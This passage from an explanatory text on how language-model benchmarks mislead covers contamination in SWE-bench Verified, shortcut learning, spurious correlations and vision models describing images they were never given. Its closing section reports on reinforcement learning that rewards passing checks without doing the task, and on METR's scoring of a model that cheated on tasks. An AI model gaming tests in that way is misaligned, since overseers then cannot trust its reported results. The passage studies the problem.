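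The shift gap is harder to judge. P consists of text from the web, while Q consists of requests to fix a program, summarise a contract or explain a test result. P contains material relevant to all of these, but in different forms and proportions. An average over so much text also hides rare failures. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on reading the word "not" correctly, and that two models differ only at those tokens, where one gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. Their losses there are 0.01 and 4.61, but their average losses differ by less than 0.00005.

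Developers compare language models mainly on *benchmarks*, sets of test questions about particular tasks. Many benchmarks are on the web, so a model may have trained on the questions.

### Test questions in the training text

Reusing a held-out set gradually makes it less independent of the model. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training sample, removes that independence directly. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

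Contamination can hide the generalisation gap by raising the test score. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is m + (1 − m)a. A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised a fifth of the test therefore scores 76%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a recent case. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see. The projects and the original fixes are public.

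To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some problems, all three questioned models reproduced the fix or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

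Such knowledge can let a model pass a test when the description alone does not give enough information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

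OpenAI also had engineers review the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full benchmark. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that were not in the description. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

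OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them. The evidence for exposure is strong, but the audit doesn't show how many points exposure adds to any model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

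### Changing the numbers

A developer can test for memorised answers by changing the details of a question. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a public benchmark into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models did worse when the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant remarks, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. These remarks lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by about 65 points for one small model.

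Memorisation could explain the first result, but the second looks more like the effect of a shortcut. School problems rarely include a number that doesn't matter, so a rule that uses every number works well on the source. Both results come from models of 2024 and are not evidence about how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

### Sentence patterns

A model can also use wording as a shortcut when it has not memorised the answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied patterns of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions with this pattern are about geography, a model could learn to treat the pattern as a sign of geography, whatever the words mean.

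The researchers built a training set in which each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on about 21,600 examples, then tested it on each kind of fact with both the usual pattern and a pattern from another kind. The table shows accuracy for the largest version, which has 13 billion weights.

| Prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern of another kind of fact |
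|---|---|---|
| Wording used in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, while using another fact's pattern lowered it by up to 54 points. The pattern alone was not enough, since accuracy fell to 13% when the words were replaced with random ones of the same parts of speech. Accuracy on a held-out set with the usual patterns would have been above 90%.

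It is less clear whether the model was wrong to use the pattern. Shaib and colleagues wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that one thing is related to another, so that the words would not hint at the subject. As a result, the pattern was often the best clue to which fact the prompt asked for. A model that gives a genre in response to the genre pattern has learned an association that was consistent in the training data.

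They also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. They could not see which patterns each model associated with which task, so they counted the prompts a model answered correctly as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. After they replaced some words with synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy on a task of judging the mood of short messages was 85% for familiar prompts and 48% for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%.

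This sorting can produce such a gap even in a model that ignores sentence patterns. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right in any wording. Most of the prompts it answers correctly will be easy, and most of the others will be hard. With synonyms, it will get 75% of the prompts it first answered correctly right again, but only 37.5% of the others, a gap about as large as OLMo-2's. The controlled experiment is the stronger evidence. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that the model trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models.

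### Fine-tuning on flawed examples

After pretraining, developers *fine-tune* a language model on a much smaller set of examples to make it follow instructions and give better answers. The source is narrow again, and people or other models write the examples for this purpose. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested how flaws in these examples affect three training methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate good answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. *KTO* also learns from good and bad answers, but doesn't need them in pairs.

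They fine-tuned three sizes of Llama, an open model, on training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples had a misleading pattern. They then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table shows average accuracy for four of the nine patterns, with the 10% result first.

| Pattern in the training examples | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about a text contain a date | 40% → 42% | 30% → 32% | 31% → 30% |
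| The answer is never in the first 30% of the text | 44% → 32% | 30% → 29% | 31% → 30% |
| The preferred response is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 20% | 31% → 28% |
| Answers to arithmetic problems are all from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 80% → 75% | 79% → 78% |

The pattern did serious harm only when following it interfered with the task. A model that has learned to reply "no answer" gets most real questions wrong. It would still do well on held-out examples with the same flaw, because "no answer" would be right for 90% of them. A model that has learned to add dates can still answer correctly, so the accuracy in the first row doesn't show whether the models learned to add them. The rise in arithmetic accuracy after supervised training is unexplained.

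Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of flaw. But the methods are hard to compare because supervised training made three passes through the data, at a learning rate four to seven times higher than that of the other two methods, which made one pass. Supervised training may have learned the "no answer" pattern more strongly because it changed the models more. All the training sets also contained some misleading examples, so the experiment has no control without them.

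### Answering without the picture

Many language models now accept images as well as text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looked for spurious correlations in such models. It collected questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, kept those where a misleading feature seemed to be the cause, and generated new images with the same feature to confirm it. This produced 1,364 questions covering 124 kinds of spurious correlation. The best of 15 models got 37.1% right. Fine-tuning on some kinds of correlation raised accuracy on others to 78.4%, which suggests that a model can learn to rely less on misleading context in general. Because the questions came from known errors, the low scores don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

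Another possible shortcut is to ignore the image. A classifier trained on SNLI could often choose the right label without the premise, and Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, report a similar problem with questions about images. They asked models 200 such questions without supplying the images. On average, each model described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. They call such a description a *mirage*.

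They then removed the images from six established benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

This ratio exaggerates the role of the text because it counts lucky guesses. If a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with the image, and 50% right without it by guessing, the ratio is 71%, even though the text alone didn't help it answer. We can correct for guessing on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, using the counts that Asadi and colleagues give. The questions have options A to E, so we can assume that guessing gets 20% right.

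| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

Even after the correction, two of the models kept more than half of their advantage over guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro kept much less. Images added 36.7 points to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which contradicts the claim by Asadi and colleagues that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added.

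To show how much the text can reveal, they fine-tuned a small text-only model on the training questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than ten points on average. The base model was released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in pretraining. But the training and test questions came from the same source and shared hidden cues. The result is strong evidence that a model can score well on the benchmark by using these cues, but not that the other models did so, since they had not had the same training on its questions.

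Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. When they compared three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. The method also removes questions that require the image, because a model can guess the answer. If three models each guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

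Results on the remaining questions suggest that models rely on images more in some benchmarks than in others. On MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects, the models got 67% to 73% of these questions right with images. No model had got any of them right without images, so the images must have contributed a great deal. On MicroVQA, the models got only 15% to 23% right, about what guessing would give. They may not have been able to use those images, or the selection may have kept mainly very hard or mislabelled questions. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

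A model's behaviour without an image is also only indirect evidence of how it behaves with one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison between its answers with and without the image as a proxy, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image. A missing image is an unusual input, and a model might invent an image when none is given but still use a real one properly.

Further training can reduce how often models invent answers about images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method tested on ten models. When the image was blank or the wrong one, the models gave answers it could not support in 45% to 88% of cases before the further training and in 3% to 18% afterwards. The remaining failures involved real images of the right kind that were not the ones the question was about. The models also began to refuse some questions with valid images.

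### Predicting people without the instructions

Researchers also disagree about Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, because of tests that remove part of its input. Its developers fine-tuned Llama on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than models psychologists had designed for each experiment, and it did well on some experiments unlike those in its training data. The developers presented it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

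Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether these predictions depended on understanding the experiments. They took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted human behaviour best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.
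- They removed everything except the participant's sequence of choices.

They measured the probability Centaur assigned to each choice people made, rather than how often its top prediction was right. In the first two conditions, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. In the third, which left only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Its predictions were significantly better with the original input than in any of the three conditions, so it made some use of the information they removed.

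Liu and Ding attribute the problem to overfitting and to Centaur's reliance on statistical cues in the data. The second explanation fits the held-out results better, because a model that had only memorised its training participants would have failed on new ones. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices in predictable ways, so cues learned from the training participants also help predict new ones. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage came from these patterns in the sequence of choices. When they removed the history of choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

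The test with the instruction to output J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and its input showed participants who were not following that instruction, so a good predictor would ignore the instruction. The results from inputs with only the choices are stronger evidence, because those inputs contained no information about the experiment.

The sequence is a sound basis for predicting a similar participant's next choice, but it is a shortcut if the purpose is to explain how people respond to a task. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism but had received no reply when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider project, but that the critics had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

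### Passing the check and doing the task

Developers also train language models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The loss now depends on the check, which may disagree with the task. This adds a third gap to the generalisation gap and the shift gap:

R_Q(task) − R_Q(check)

Here R_Q(check) is the probability that the model fails the check on the target, and R_Q(task) is the probability that it fails to do the task. Suppose a model passes the check on 90 of 100 tasks but did only 70 of those 90, and also did two of the 10 that the check rejected. Its measured error is 10%, its true error is 28%, and the gap is 18 points. A perfect sample from the target would not close this gap, because the same check would score every example.

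The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified can reject correct work. Accepting incorrect work is a bigger problem in training, because it rewards attempts that pass the tests without doing the task.

Cheating also complicates measurement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. More test tasks would have made each estimate more precise, but would not have settled how to score those attempts.
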